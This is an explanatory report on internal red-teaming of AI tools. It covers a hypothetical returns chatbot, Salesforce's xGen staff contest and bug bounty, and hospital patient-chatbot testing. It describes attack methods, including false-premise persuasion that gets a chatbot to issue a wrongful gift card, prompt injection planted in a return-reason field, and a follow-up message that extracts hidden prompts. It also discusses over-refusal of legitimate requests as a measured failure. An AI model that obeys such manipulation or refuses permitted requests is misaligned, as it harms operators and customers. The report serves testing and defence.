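# How companies use their own staff to red-team AI tools before launch

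## What staff do when they test an AI tool before launch

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it behave in ways its maker does not want, to find and fix its flaws. It is called internal red-teaming when the testers work for the company that builds or deploys the system, and external when they come from outside. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the practice as structured testing, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

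The "red" in "red team" goes back to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, kept red for the Soviet side in its Cold War simulations. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency formed red teams to probe the security of classified systems. The term later passed from computer security to AI, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that researchers there still disagree about its scope.

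Suppose a shop is about to launch a chatbot that handles returns. The chatbot uses a language model to write replies, and it can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop's rules allow a refund only to the card that paid, and only after the goods have come back. To find failures before real customers do, a red-teamer poses as a customer and claims that the card has expired and that someone on the phone already agreed to a gift card instead. The chatbot issues an £80 gift card, breaking the shop's rules.

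A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. Prompt injection is text in a system's input that makes the system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this works because the application joins the operator's trusted instructions and an outsider's untrusted text into a single prompt. A customer can type the hostile text straight into the chat or plant it somewhere the chatbot will read it later, for instance by wording a "reason for return" entry like a note from the shop's manager. The gift-card customer needed neither technique, because a plausible story was enough.

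Some failures involve no attacker. Salesforce's *AI Red Teaming* separates malicious use from "benign misuse", in which a well-meaning user accidentally triggers a bad answer. Its example is a user who types "Acme Kinc" when trying to ask about a company called Acme Inc.

### How it differs from other testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so anyone can run it on two systems and compare the results. The shop could keep 500 old return requests and run each new version of the chatbot on them. This catches only the failures that somebody thought to include, whereas a red-teamer reads the chatbot's last reply and adapts the next message to it. According to SC Media, Microsoft's red team considers red-teaming better equipped than benchmarks to deal with new kinds of harm. Some recent work combines the two. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a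 retail agent (a language model that can take actions through software tools) with simulated customers who adapt their stories as the agent replies.

Ordinary quality testing, which checks whether the tool does its job, is separate from red-teaming. Nakash, Kour and colleagues explain why in an IBM study, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). If an attacker tries to cancel a non-cancellable flight and the agent bungles the request to the booking system, the agent has failed as software, but the attacker has gained nothing. Conversely, the returns chatbot might process every honest return correctly and still send £80 to someone who lies.

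Staff may also use a product for their own work before its public release, which software companies call dogfooding. They come across flaws by chance, but few would think to test for deliberate misuse, such as trying to return a kettle they never bought.

A bug bounty pays people for each flaw they report, sometimes with no end date. Salesforce recommends bounties for the period after launch, to catch harms that the earlier testing missed.

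### Who does the testing

Some companies keep a permanent internal team that works full-time on attacking the company's products. Others hold time-limited contests in which employees from any department compete to make a tool fail. Contractors sell this kind of testing by the project. Bots can send thousands of prepared attacks, or a language model can play a particular customer for a whole conversation. Companies also invite outside experts who have knowledge their own staff lack, and a few open the testing to the public.

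These categories overlap in practice. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Three were engineers who also worked as red-teamers, and one was a product manager for school education whose duties included red-teaming. The teams ranged from four people to fifty. One contractor said his company looks for unusually aggressive users and places them among the professionals. More than half of the interviewees had done the work for less than a year. Eleven of the red-teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not yet rely on them. The sample is small and was drawn partly from participants' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these staffing arrangements are, but it suggests that a "red team" may consist of people with other jobs.

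### One round of testing

The shop first has to decide which harms to look for. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends starting without a list. Testers explore freely, the organisers turn the findings into a list of harms with definitions and examples, and testers in later rounds work from that list and add to it. The shop's list might include refunds to the wrong account, refunds for goods that were never returned, and leaks of another customer's address.

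Companies choose testers partly according to the harms they plan to test for. A security specialist can look for prompt injection, and someone who has worked on the returns desk knows what customers claim. Microsoft recommends a mix of people with an adversarial mindset and ordinary users who had no part in building the product. It also suggests giving testers written instructions on what to test, how long to spend and how to record results, and perhaps rotating testers between harms so that someone new looks at each one.

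Testers then start attacking the tool. At Salesforce, they either pick their own risks and write their own prompts, or work through one category at a time, sometimes playing a user described in a written persona. Nakash and colleagues found that successful attackers in their experiment introduced false premises, left out facts that would have triggered a refusal, and kept pressing after the agent refused. Attackers who failed to establish a false premise at first often succeeded by reintroducing it later. So the tester at the shop doesn't mention that the goods are still at home, and brings up the phone call again three messages after the first refusal.

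Testers log every attempt with the date, the exact input, the output and, if possible, an identifier that lets someone reproduce it. Microsoft finds that a shared spreadsheet is often the simplest format, because testers can borrow ideas from one another and avoid duplicating work. If the chatbot can take actions, testers also need to check what it did, because it may say it sent a gift card when it did not, or send one without mentioning it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues check which tools the chatbot used and compare the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the state that correct handling would have produced.

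Someone must then grade each attempt, and the result can depend on the standard used. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the forbidden action. *TACT-Bench* also fails an agent that resists the fraud but does not complete the legitimate alternative the customer then asks for. A chatbot that refuses a fraudulent gift card request and then a proper refund would pass under the first standard but fail under the second.

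To fix the problem, the shop can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, make the refund software reject any destination except the original card, require a human to approve large refunds, or postpone the launch. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming is only for show unless companies track each problem, rank it by risk, and check that the fix has not created a new one.

Testing again, with and without the fix, shows whether it worked. It should include honest customers, because the easiest way to prevent bad refunds is to refuse all refunds. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and attack tests alone will not reveal it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues pair each attack with at least one related request that the rules permit, and their combined score gives an agent credit for a safe refusal only in proportion to its success on the permitted requests. They tried two defences on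 six models:

| Defence | How it works | Average fall in failures under attack | Effect on the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-Guard | Fixed checks written from the shop's rules | 8.35 points | Rose for all six models |
| Policy-Guard | A second language model reads the conversation and blocks actions that break the rules | 9.41 points | Rose on average, fell for two models |

Policy-Guard cut failures under attack from 28.2% to 25.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but the combined score also fell, from 66.4% to 63.7%. A team that looked only at failures under attack would have picked Policy-Guard.

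### Attack success rate

Testers often summarise a round as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a stated grader judges to have produced the unwanted behaviour. If 12 of 100 attempts get a wrongful refund, the rate is 12%. This rate can change a lot without any change to the chatbot. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many comparisons between such rates are unsound.

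The simplest reason is the number of tries. Suppose a false story works on the returns chatbot once in 100 attempts. If testers try it once, the expected success rate is 1%. If they can repeat it and count it as successful when it works at least once, the chance of success after *k* independent tries is 1 − 0.99^*k*, or about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The number 392 comes from a study that reported 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study used the best of 392 responses to each prompt for its own method but only one response for the rival.

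Real attempts don't fit the formula exactly, because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Nakash and colleagues ran 20 forbidden airline requests four times each against GPT-4o, now an old model. The attacks succeeded in 70% of runs. Across the four tries, 85% of the requests got through at least once, and the other three failed every time. If every request had had the same 70% chance on each try, the expected share getting through at least once would have been above 99%.

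The measured failure rate also depends on the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a grader that correctly grades 80% of the answers from each. The grader still reports a failure rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen when it makes different mistakes on each system. Suppose it grades 200 conversations with each, 100 of them real failures. With the first system, it catches 76 of the failures and wrongly flags 16 harmless conversations, for a total of 92, or 46%. With the second, it catches 90 and wrongly flags 30, for a total of 120, or 60%.

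The choice of prompts may matter most. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model answered it. A high success rate on prompts like these is weak evidence about a model's safety. Prompts can also be too weak. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 11.8% of tasks in *TACT-Bench* when the simulated customers had a forbidden goal but no prescribed strategy. It failed on 28.2% of the same tasks when the customers had a worked-out story and a series of persuasion tactics. In a related set of tasks, the customers began the attack only after getting help with an unrelated, legitimate request, and the model failed on 42.2%.

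Even when staff grade the results carefully, the failure rate applies only to the attacks they chose to try. Microsoft warns against using the examples a red team finds to measure how widespread a harm is. If testers get a chatbot to issue twelve wrongful refunds, they have shown that it can fail, but not how often real customers would make it fail.

### The model and the finished product

The shop probably rents its language model and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not normally see), access to order records, and the software that issues refunds. Testers who send prompts to the model without these additions can learn whether it will write abuse or explain how to make a weapon, but not whether the finished tool will give away £80, because the model alone has no refund rules and cannot issue refunds.

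Connecting the parts creates new ways to fail. The model may treat a customer's note as an instruction from the shop, the order system may return someone else's address, or the refund software may accept any card number. The product can also be safer than the model inside it, for example if the refund software blocks a payment that the model tries to make. Test results for the model alone, good or bad, therefore do not carry over to the product. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red-teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the system around it.

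Microsoft recommends testing before and after fixes, using the same interface as customers wherever possible. Testing through that interface has to wait until there is a product to try, which leaves little time to act on the results. In the organisations that Ren and colleagues studied, red-teaming often came after development and just before public release, when findings could do little to change the early design.

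## Salesforce's staff contest to break its language model

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, held its first staff red-teaming contest on a language model rather than a finished product. The model belonged to xGen, a family developed by the company's researchers. Other Salesforce teams build on these models, some of which power internal tools or products for customers, such as the coding assistant Agentforce for Developers. A flaw in an xGen model could therefore appear in several products. Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text-Generation Model for Safety* describes the contest in detail so that other organisations can run their own.

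More than 100 employees took part over several weeks, some online from around the world and others in person in Palo Alto, California. The organisers came from AI research, from the Office of Ethical and Humane Use (which reviews products for possible harm to people) and from Offensive Security, whose staff attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. The core team had ten members. The organisers wanted to test for harms that matter to businesses because they had seen few red-teaming exercises do so.

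Salesforce does not say when the contest took place, but it was probably no later than early 2024. The company says the results inspired research into prompt leakage, in which an attacker gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions or the documents supplied with them. A study of that subject by Agarwal, Fabbri and colleagues, *Prompt Leakage effect and defense strategies for multi-turn LLM interactions*, came out in April 2024, and three of its six authors had helped organise the contest. If Salesforce means this study, the contest took place before it.

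### What the testers could do

Any employee could join. The organisers advertised in internal channels about AI, product testing and security, hoping to attract people with varied backgrounds. These channels probably reached employees already interested in AI or security more than others, such as payroll staff. Some participants knew the standard jailbreaks, while others had never attacked an AI model. Salesforce does not break down the participants by job, country or language.

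The organisers suggested seven lines of attack but let testers try anything else. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Line of attack | What testers tried to make the model do | What a success might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Business use | Reveal sensitive Salesforce customer data | It prints a client's contact list |
| General use | State falsehoods or misinformation | It gives the wrong date for an election |
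| Brand protection | Disparage Salesforce or another public company | It writes a slogan mocking Salesforce |
| Behaviour | Contradict itself | It gives opposite answers to the same question |
| Languages | Do something in another language that it won't do in English | It refuses to write an insult in English, then writes it in Welsh |
| Security | Fall for a known prompt injection | It obeys a message telling it to ignore its instructions |
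| Code | Write inefficient code | Its program reads the same file a thousand times |

Some of these failures are much more serious than others. Salesforce could lose a client if the model leaked that client's data, while inefficient code may only waste computing time. Some failures are also harder for a tester to recognise. Salesforce does not mention connecting the model to any customer records. If the model had no access to such records, a contact list in its reply could have come from its training data or been invented, and the tester might not be able to tell which.

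The organisers encouraged long messages and conversations of many turns as well as single prompts. Agarwal and colleagues tried to extract hidden instructions or documents from ten models, and their first attempt succeeded 17.7% of the time on average. When they sent a second message claiming that the model had forgotten to reveal the text as directed, the rate rose to 86.2%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now old, so the figures can't be used to judge current ones.

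Testers in earlier exercises had found it tedious to copy their prompts into a spreadsheet. For the contest, testers used a chat page that required no programming and automatically saved each prompt and response, the tester's feedback and a conversation identifier. People competing for a prize have less reason to share ideas in a spreadsheet. After the contest, Salesforce held sessions where all the testers could discuss their strategies.

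Testers could write in any style or language, clear the conversation and start again, or edit the system prompt. Some of the winning attacks involved editing the system prompt. Customers using a finished product usually can't do that, so these attacks are weak evidence of what a customer could achieve. They are more useful to the Salesforce teams that build on xGen, which need to know whether a badly written system prompt could weaken the model's safeguards. The organisers checked whether attacks with an edited system prompt succeeded more often, but they did not publish the answer.

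### What the prizes rewarded

A tester could mark an attack as successful at any point in a conversation. The organisers used these reports to calculate an attack success rate and to rank testers on a live leaderboard. Four people won prizes for the most successful attacks, and three won prizes for the most interesting ones.

Counting successful attacks rewards testers who repeat an easy one. Suppose one tester finds a role-play that makes the model mock a company, then repeats it with 30 company names. Another spends an afternoon getting the model to reveal a stranger's home address. The first tester would score 30 on the leaderboard and the second would score one, although each found one flaw and the second flaw is worse. Salesforce does not say whether it removed near-duplicates, gave serious failures more weight or checked the winners' claims before awarding the prizes.

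Repeats have some value because they show that a flaw was not a fluke, and developers need many examples of a bad response to train a model to avoid it. Salesforce cites this as an advantage of having testers work through one category of harm at a time.

However, software can now produce many of the repeats. Salesforce's *Automating the Adversary* describes fuzzai, a tool the company's security staff built in 2024. It uses a language model to reword an attack while keeping its meaning, sends the new versions to the system being tested, and has a grader classify the replies. Another check catches failed rewordings, such as those where the language model answers the harmful request instead of rewriting it. Salesforce used fuzzai to find nearly 60 problems across eight of its technologies. If a program can turn one attack into hundreds, employees' time is better spent finding new attacks than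 rewording old ones.

A tester could win the prize for interesting attacks with a single original idea. This prize may also have rewarded a wider range of people than the prize for the number of attacks, which went to an AI researcher, two security engineers and a security product manager. The winners for interesting attacks were an AI researcher, a policy manager and a communications lead. Their attacks included creative role-playing, and some dealt with election integrity or broke Salesforce's rules on acceptable uses of its AI. Without this prize, nobody outside security and AI research would have won, though seven winners are too few to establish a pattern.

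Testers who report their own results while competing for a prize have a reason to claim doubtful successes. Honest testers can also count successes that aren't real or miss ones that are, for instance by failing to notice that a confident answer is false. The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If a tester sends 20 prompts in one conversation and only the last one works, the rate is 100% per conversation but 5% per prompt. Salesforce does not say which measure it used.

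Independent judges could reduce these problems. At a public contest at DEF CON, a security conference, a panel assessed the flaws that competitors submitted, according to *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But judging takes time, so a leaderboard that depended on it could not be live. One compromise would be to use self-reports for the leaderboard and have judges review only the leading testers' claims before awarding the prizes.

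Testers in the Salesforce contest could also remain anonymous. Salesforce says that most of the unconventional, "out-of-the-box" attacks came from anonymous testers, but it gives no numbers. Employees may be reluctant to type racist abuse or insults about their employer under their own names, even when the company has asked them to, and anonymity would remove that worry. But people with unusual ideas may have been more likely to choose anonymity, and might have tried the same attacks without it.

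Anonymity is harder to combine with prizes. Salesforce named all seven winners and does not say whether anonymous testers could win or appear on the leaderboard. If they could not win, the prize for interesting attacks excluded the people who supplied most of the unconventional ones. A company could avoid this by showing pseudonyms on the leaderboard and having one organiser keep the real names. That organiser could also ask testers to explain attacks that nobody else understood.

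### What Salesforce did with the prompts

The contest produced thousands of prompts and responses. Salesforce reviewed them using human reviewers, simple rules and other language models. It sorted them by type of harm, such as privacy, bias and toxicity, and calculated a success rate and a refusal rate for each type. A high success rate suggested that the developers needed to do more work on that type of harm.

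The testers chose what to attack, which weakens these comparisons. If the security engineers mostly tried to extract private data while beginners mostly tried to provoke insults, the model would look weaker on privacy even if it were equally weak on both. Assigning testers to harms at random would make the comparisons fairer but give the testers less freedom to explore.

The reviewers also looked for features that successful attacks shared. They compared short attacks with long ones and single messages with longer conversations, and checked whether the language or the presence of code made a difference.

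The reviewers studied refusals separately. Sometimes the model declined or gave a mild warning and then answered anyway, which Salesforce calls a circular refusal. A rule that searches for "I can't answer that" could wrongly count such a reply as safe. The reviewers also looked for over-refusal, but people trying to break a model have little reason to send the ordinary requests that would reveal it.

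Salesforce also checked the prompts against its Trust Layer, a set of filters and data protections that it uses with language models in its products, to see whether the detectors for toxic language and prompt injection would flag them.

Salesforce used the results to train several xGen models for safety and to improve the prompt injection detector. It is unclear how much safer the models became, because Salesforce's write-up gives no success rate, overall or for any type of harm, and does not compare any model before and after the training.

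Salesforce used fuzzai to generate training examples for the detector and then test it, repeating the process several times. The detector's recall, the share of real injections it catches, improved by 27%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, fell to a third of the previous model's. The training examples were derived from "public and private datasets", but Salesforce does not say whether these included the contest's prompts, so it is unclear whether the contest contributed to these improvements.

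Salesforce would have to attack the retrained models again to find out what the contest achieved. Reusing the same prompts could make the training look more effective than it was, because the models had already learned from them. A better test would use some original prompts that were kept out of the training, along with new attacks invented by people.

In October 2024, Salesforce published advice that would make such a test easier. It recommended giving each test prompt a unique identifier, recording where it came from and restricting who can edit it, so that other teams can repeat the test. It also recommended agreeing on definitions before grading begins. Typing hundreds of prompts into a chat page is impractical, so engineers need a way to send them by program. Salesforce says it retests after making fixes, but admits that it sometimes has to use improvised data or test plans with little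 detail.

One of the main lessons for the organisers was to have the grading system ready before the contest. Developers keep training new versions of a model, so results that take too long to process may apply to a version the developers have already replaced.

### The internal bug bounty

A contest to break a model may miss failures that honest users run into. Salesforce expects most of its users to be honest, since they are mainly people who have logged in to do their jobs. In summer 2024, an internal bug bounty at the company uncovered such a failure.

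The bounty covered Agentforce for Developers, which helps programmers write code for Salesforce's platform. Employees submitted reports of suspected flaws, and the organisers scored them with a rubric that prioritised bias, safety and privacy, according to Cha, Lugo and Tan's *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*. The highest-scoring report won a cash prize. The subtitle of the September 2024 version, *Ethical hacking practices prove successful in ensuring trusted AI products*, gives the amount as "thousands", presumably of dollars. The winner worked in product security, like several of the winners in the xGen contest.

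Some employees examined what happened when a programmer asked for code to predict which customers would buy something. They found that the tool might give weight to gender, so a company that used the code could treat men and women differently without intending to. This could happen without a jailbreak, and the programmer might not notice because the code could still run without errors. An employee who writes this sort of code is well placed to spot the problem.

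Scoring each report with a rubric avoids the main weakness of counting successes, which is that people can gain by rewording the same attack 30 times. However, a single prize gives little reward to someone who finds a real but less impressive flaw, and Salesforce does not mention paying for the other reports. By contrast, at a live event for independent hackers, Salesforce paid over $480,000 for more than 220 reports of suspected security flaws, an average of roughly $2,200 each, with individual payments of up to $32,000. An internal bounty can offer much less prize money because employees already receive a salary, although the company still pays for the hours they spend on it.

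Salesforce's responsible AI team wrote its own attack prompts for truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness, privacy and ethics, concentrating on risks that the employees' bounty reports had not covered well. The team then worked with the product's developers and AI researchers to choose narrower criteria for a coding tool, including toxic language, leaks of sensitive content and bias against protected groups, and wrote more prompts to test those.

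After this testing, the company added safeguards. Cha and colleagues report that these cut problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%. This is a clearer result than any from the xGen contest, but it reflects the whole programme of testing and fixing rather than the bounty alone. The percentage also doesn't show the starting number, so it could mean a fall from 200 bad outputs to 20 or from ten to one. Cha and colleagues do not say whether the final measurement used new prompts or the ones that had guided the safeguards, or whether the tool began to refuse more legitimate requests.

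Salesforce also encourages employees to report problems they come across while trying out its products. In a separate exercise, it asked employees to act out personas.

Salesforce says in its *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) that it files ethical problems in the same system as other software bugs. Each problem gets an owner, a severity score and a deadline, and an unresolved one can delay or block a launch. The report describes two product reviews in detail, but neither ended in a blocked launch.

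### The hired testers

In summer 2024, Salesforce also hired an outside firm to test Agentforce for Developers. The firm wrote prompts designed to make the tool produce biased or toxic output. That year, the company also had outside experts test PixelPlayground, a research model that works with more than one type of data, such as text and images. Salesforce says the experts in both cases combined attacks aimed at bias and toxicity with attacks of their own choosing.

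Salesforce argues that outsiders approach a product differently and can find risks that its staff have missed. This is plausible, because employees may share assumptions about how people will use the tool. But the company does not describe any flaw that the outside testers found, or say how many of their findings were new. Testing the same product with employees and an outside firm in the same summer could have shown how much their findings overlapped, but Salesforce published no comparison.

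Cha and colleagues advise companies that hire outside testers to choose a firm with a record of similar testing in the same field. The testers need to understand the company's products and terminology, and they need programming skills to produce useful prompts in large numbers. The client should give them examples of good and bad attack prompts, then check samples of their work and give feedback throughout the testing. Hiring outsiders therefore still takes time from employees who know the product.

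They also recommend limiting an outside test to one group of products or a few types of risk, because this produces more and better results than trying to break everything at once. The xGen contest was broader. It suggested seven lines of attack but let participants ignore them all, because the organisers wanted to discover risks they had not thought of, and a narrow brief would have made that harder. A narrower test makes more sense once a company has some idea of where the problems are. For example, if one of its models does badly on a toxicity benchmark, Salesforce has testers focus on finding out what kind of toxic text the model produces.

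## Clinicians and hospital staff testing chatbots for patients

A dangerous medical answer is harder to recognise than a slogan mocking Salesforce, which any employee can see is a failure without special training, because the medical answer can be polite, fluent and mostly correct. Hospitals already employ people who can judge such answers. Several American hospital systems released chatbots for patients in 2026, but they have published more about how they staged the releases than about who tried to make the chatbots fail.

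### PatientGPT at Hartford HealthCare

Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026) announced PatientGPT on 26 March. Hartford HealthCare is a hospital system in Connecticut that owns a stake in K Health, the AI company that developed the tool. Patients open PatientGPT in Hartford's online portal, where it can read their medical records.

*Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role* (Palmer, 2026) describes a chatbot with two modes. If a patient asks a general question, the chatbot answers from a large knowledge base and sometimes adds details from the patient's record. If the patient describes symptoms, it switches to an intake mode where fixed clinical flowcharts guide some of its questions. It then triages the patient, deciding how urgently they need care and where they should get it. If the patient needs urgent or emergency care, the chatbot refuses to answer anything further.

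In an early red-teaming study, PatientGPT failed in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios. The chatbot underestimated urgent symptoms, sent people to the wrong kind of care and invented clinical details. Palmer does not say who did the testing, so the testers could have been Hartford's clinicians, K Health's engineers or outsiders. She also does not mention a staff contest like Salesforce's or a second failure rate measured after fixes.

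Adam Rodman, a doctor and researcher in Boston, told Palmer that an 8.5% failure rate is not abnormal for red-teaming, and that a very low rate would suggest the testers had not tried hard enough. But the study did not specify its high-risk scenarios, so the rate is hard to interpret. It would be alarming for textbook heart attacks but might be respectable for rare conditions with misleading symptoms.

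Hartford first released the tool to a limited number of adult patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hartford HealthCare, K Health launch PatientGPT*. A clinician monitored every conversation in this pilot. K Health's founder, Ran Shaul, told Palmer that 400 conversations had revealed no apparent safety issues and that "we think we passed the test".

Some AI researchers doubted that 400 conversations were enough. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 0.75%, because at that rate 400 clean conversations in a row would still occur about 5% of the time (0.9925^400 ≈ 0.05). That would mean about 75 failures in the next 10,000 conversations. The pilot is weaker evidence about triage. In Hartford's early testing, patients asked about their own symptoms about a third of the time. If the same was true of the pilot, only about 133 conversations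 tested the intake mode, and by the same calculation its failure rate could have been as high as about 2.2%. Few of those patients are likely to have had an emergency.

Hartford's own doctors and managers also reviewed the tool. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who runs Hartford's medical group, said in an interview for *Is Patient-Facing AI a Trusted Source of Information for Patients?* (Cheney, 2026) that every AI tool goes through clinical, legal, compliance, quality, safety and cybersecurity checks, among others. Hartford also conducted two studies of PatientGPT under institutional review boards, which protect research participants. It analysed 200 patient interactions for quality and safety, but reviewing real conversations is not red-teaming. Cheney does not say whether those 200 were among the 400 in the pilot.

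It is unclear when the pilot ended. Palmer reported on 13 April that Hartford would offer PatientGPT to tens of thousands of patients that week. The American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) still called it a pilot on 19 May, with nearly 400 conversations to date, though that count may repeat the earlier figure.

For the wider release, Hartford planned to have clinicians review a random set of about 20 conversations a day. If patients held 1,000 conversations a day and two went dangerously wrong, the clinicians would see at least one of the two on only about one day in 25. A separate AI agent therefore reviews every conversation, and Hartford planned a study of each batch of about 1,000. Laurah Turner, a medical educator at the University of Cincinnati, asked Palmer how anyone would find out if the chatbot underestimated a patient's symptoms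 and the AI reviewer missed the error. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, notes that reviews of the field consistently identify the lack of assessment after launch as a critical gap.

### Other hospital launches

Sutter Health in California and Reid Health, which serves parts of Indiana and Ohio, chose Emmie, a chatbot from the medical records company Epic. Epic built automated tests for Emmie, and its own developers red-teamed the chatbot to find where it needed safeguards.

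Sutter began with fewer than 100 users. Reid started in April with a small group of employees, who could ask about results and trends in their own medical records. Palmer does not say that Reid asked them to try to break the chatbot, so this was closer to dogfooding than to red-teaming. Reid's chief digital officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, told Palmer that he did not really have any data yet. The hospital had neither the staff nor the money to build its own chatbot, according to TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it*. A hospital in that position probably has to rely heavily on the vendor's testing.

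Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee limited its tool to asking patients about their symptoms and helping them write a message to their care team. The tool gives no medical advice. A poor draft could still leave out an urgent symptom, but a clinician answers the patient.

K Health has also launched PatientGPT products with Novant Health (EMARKETER, *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance*) and with Atlantic Health in New Jersey (Atlantic Health, 2026). Hartford's results may not apply to them, since a chatbot that correctly recognises an emergency can still fail if it sends the patient to a closed clinic.

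*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports a developer's pre-release tests, in which clinicians talked to an AI care agent and flagged safety concerns across four versions of the system. The rate of incorrect advice that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to 0.00%. The developer calls this the complete elimination of severe risk, which is too strong. The margin of error on the first figure (0.25% to 0.44%) implies roughly 14,000 tests. If the clinicians tested the last version as many times and found no such advice, the true rate could still be about one in 4,700.

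### What clinicians found in ChatGPT

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event where 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals tested ChatGPT. Stanford University researchers led the event independently of OpenAI, which makes it external red-teaming, but a hospital could run the same exercise with its own staff.

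The participants produced 376 prompts based on realistic clinical work. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access, and the researchers later ran the same prompts on GPT-4o. Six medically trained reviewers re-examined the responses for possible harm to patients, privacy breaches, factual errors and bias, and added comments.

Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate. The rate was 25.8% for GPT-3.5, 16.5% for GPT-4, 17.8% for GPT-4 with internet access and 20.4% for GPT-4o. About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors, and a third showed bias. All four models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how current chatbots perform.

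The study still offers evidence about retesting. All four models answered 198 of the prompts acceptably, and all four failed on 12. The other 166 prompts (44%) drew inappropriate answers from some models but not others. GPT-3.5 answered 279 prompts acceptably, but 81 of those (29%) drew an inappropriate answer from a newer model. Each model answered each prompt only once, so chance may explain some of these changes. Even so, a hospital should repeat its tests when a vendor replaces the model inside a chatbot, even if the new model is better on average.

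The results also show why testers should record how serious each failure is. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, gives the share of all responses that could have harmed a patient who followed them.

| Task | Responses | Inappropriate | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plan | 448 | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Fact checking | 280 | 23.9% | 1.8% |
| Patient communication | 280 | 20.7% | 3.2% |
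| Diagnosis | 176 | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Summarising text | 172 | 22.7% | 4.7% |
| Writing notes | 44 | 22.7% | 4.5% |
| Other | 104 | 23.1% | 5.8% |

Treatment plans had the lowest rate of inappropriate answers but the highest rate of potentially harmful ones. A team that prioritized fixes only by the overall rate of inappropriate answers would have addressed treatment plans last.

Some failures took a lot of work to confirm. When a tester asked for three references to support advice on pain, GPT-4 cited three real papers, but a reviewer found that none of them supported the advice, and one was a trial of treatments for depression. Other failures appeared only when testers compared answers to prompts that were identical except for the patient's race, gender or name. A plan for a White patient after a fall included pain management, while the plan for a Black patient left it out.

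People without medical expertise could have caught some of the failures. For example, GPT-3.5 calculated a baby's due date by adding 280 days to 1 September and got 30 November. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), which describes a workshop for clinicians and computer scientists, argues that clinicians can find flaws that developers may not recognise. Chang and colleagues' rates combine the work of both groups, so they don't measure how much the clinicians added.

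### An answer that a general tester would miss

One of the flawed answers in the Stanford-led study was about a patient with shortness of breath and chest pain. ChatGPT recommended keeping the patient's oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use) above 90%. It did not consider conditions such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

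Suppose a hospital's chatbot makes the same mistake with a woman who has severe COPD and uses oxygen at home. Her finger monitor reads 89%, and she asks whether to turn the oxygen up. The chatbot tells her to increase the flow until the reading is above 90%, and to call her doctor if she feels worse. A general tester would probably pass this answer because low oxygen is dangerous, the advice is clear, and the chatbot tells her when to get help.

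A clinician would worry that too much oxygen could make carbon dioxide build up in her blood, as it does in some people with severe COPD. This can cause drowsiness and eventually stop them breathing adequately. Doctors often aim for a saturation of 88% to 92% in these patients, so 89% may be right for her. The advice to call a doctor may not protect her, because she could become too drowsy to notice that she is getting worse.

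The clinician would also know what to try next. They could mention COPD only in the patient's medical record, not in her message, to see whether the chatbot checks the record. They could have the patient write back that she has a headache and feels sleepy. They could also give the same reading to someone with healthy lungs, who may need urgent care. Without that test, a developer might fix the problem by teaching the chatbot that 89% is fine.

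A safer chatbot might ask about symptoms, refuse to recommend changes to prescribed oxygen and connect the patient to a clinician. Testers should then check that it still explains how to clean the oxygen tubing.

### Newer models

Current models catch some errors that once took a clinician to spot. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested health chatbots on realistic patient interactions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 declined to give a beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways, to a patient with asthma. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 declined an oxycodone request because the patient's record showed treatment with buprenorphine, which can interact badly with other opioids. The best models rarely failed on clinical safety. In almost all of those failures, the model recognised suicidal thoughts but left out a crisis line number, an omission that a tester with no medical training could find using a checklist.

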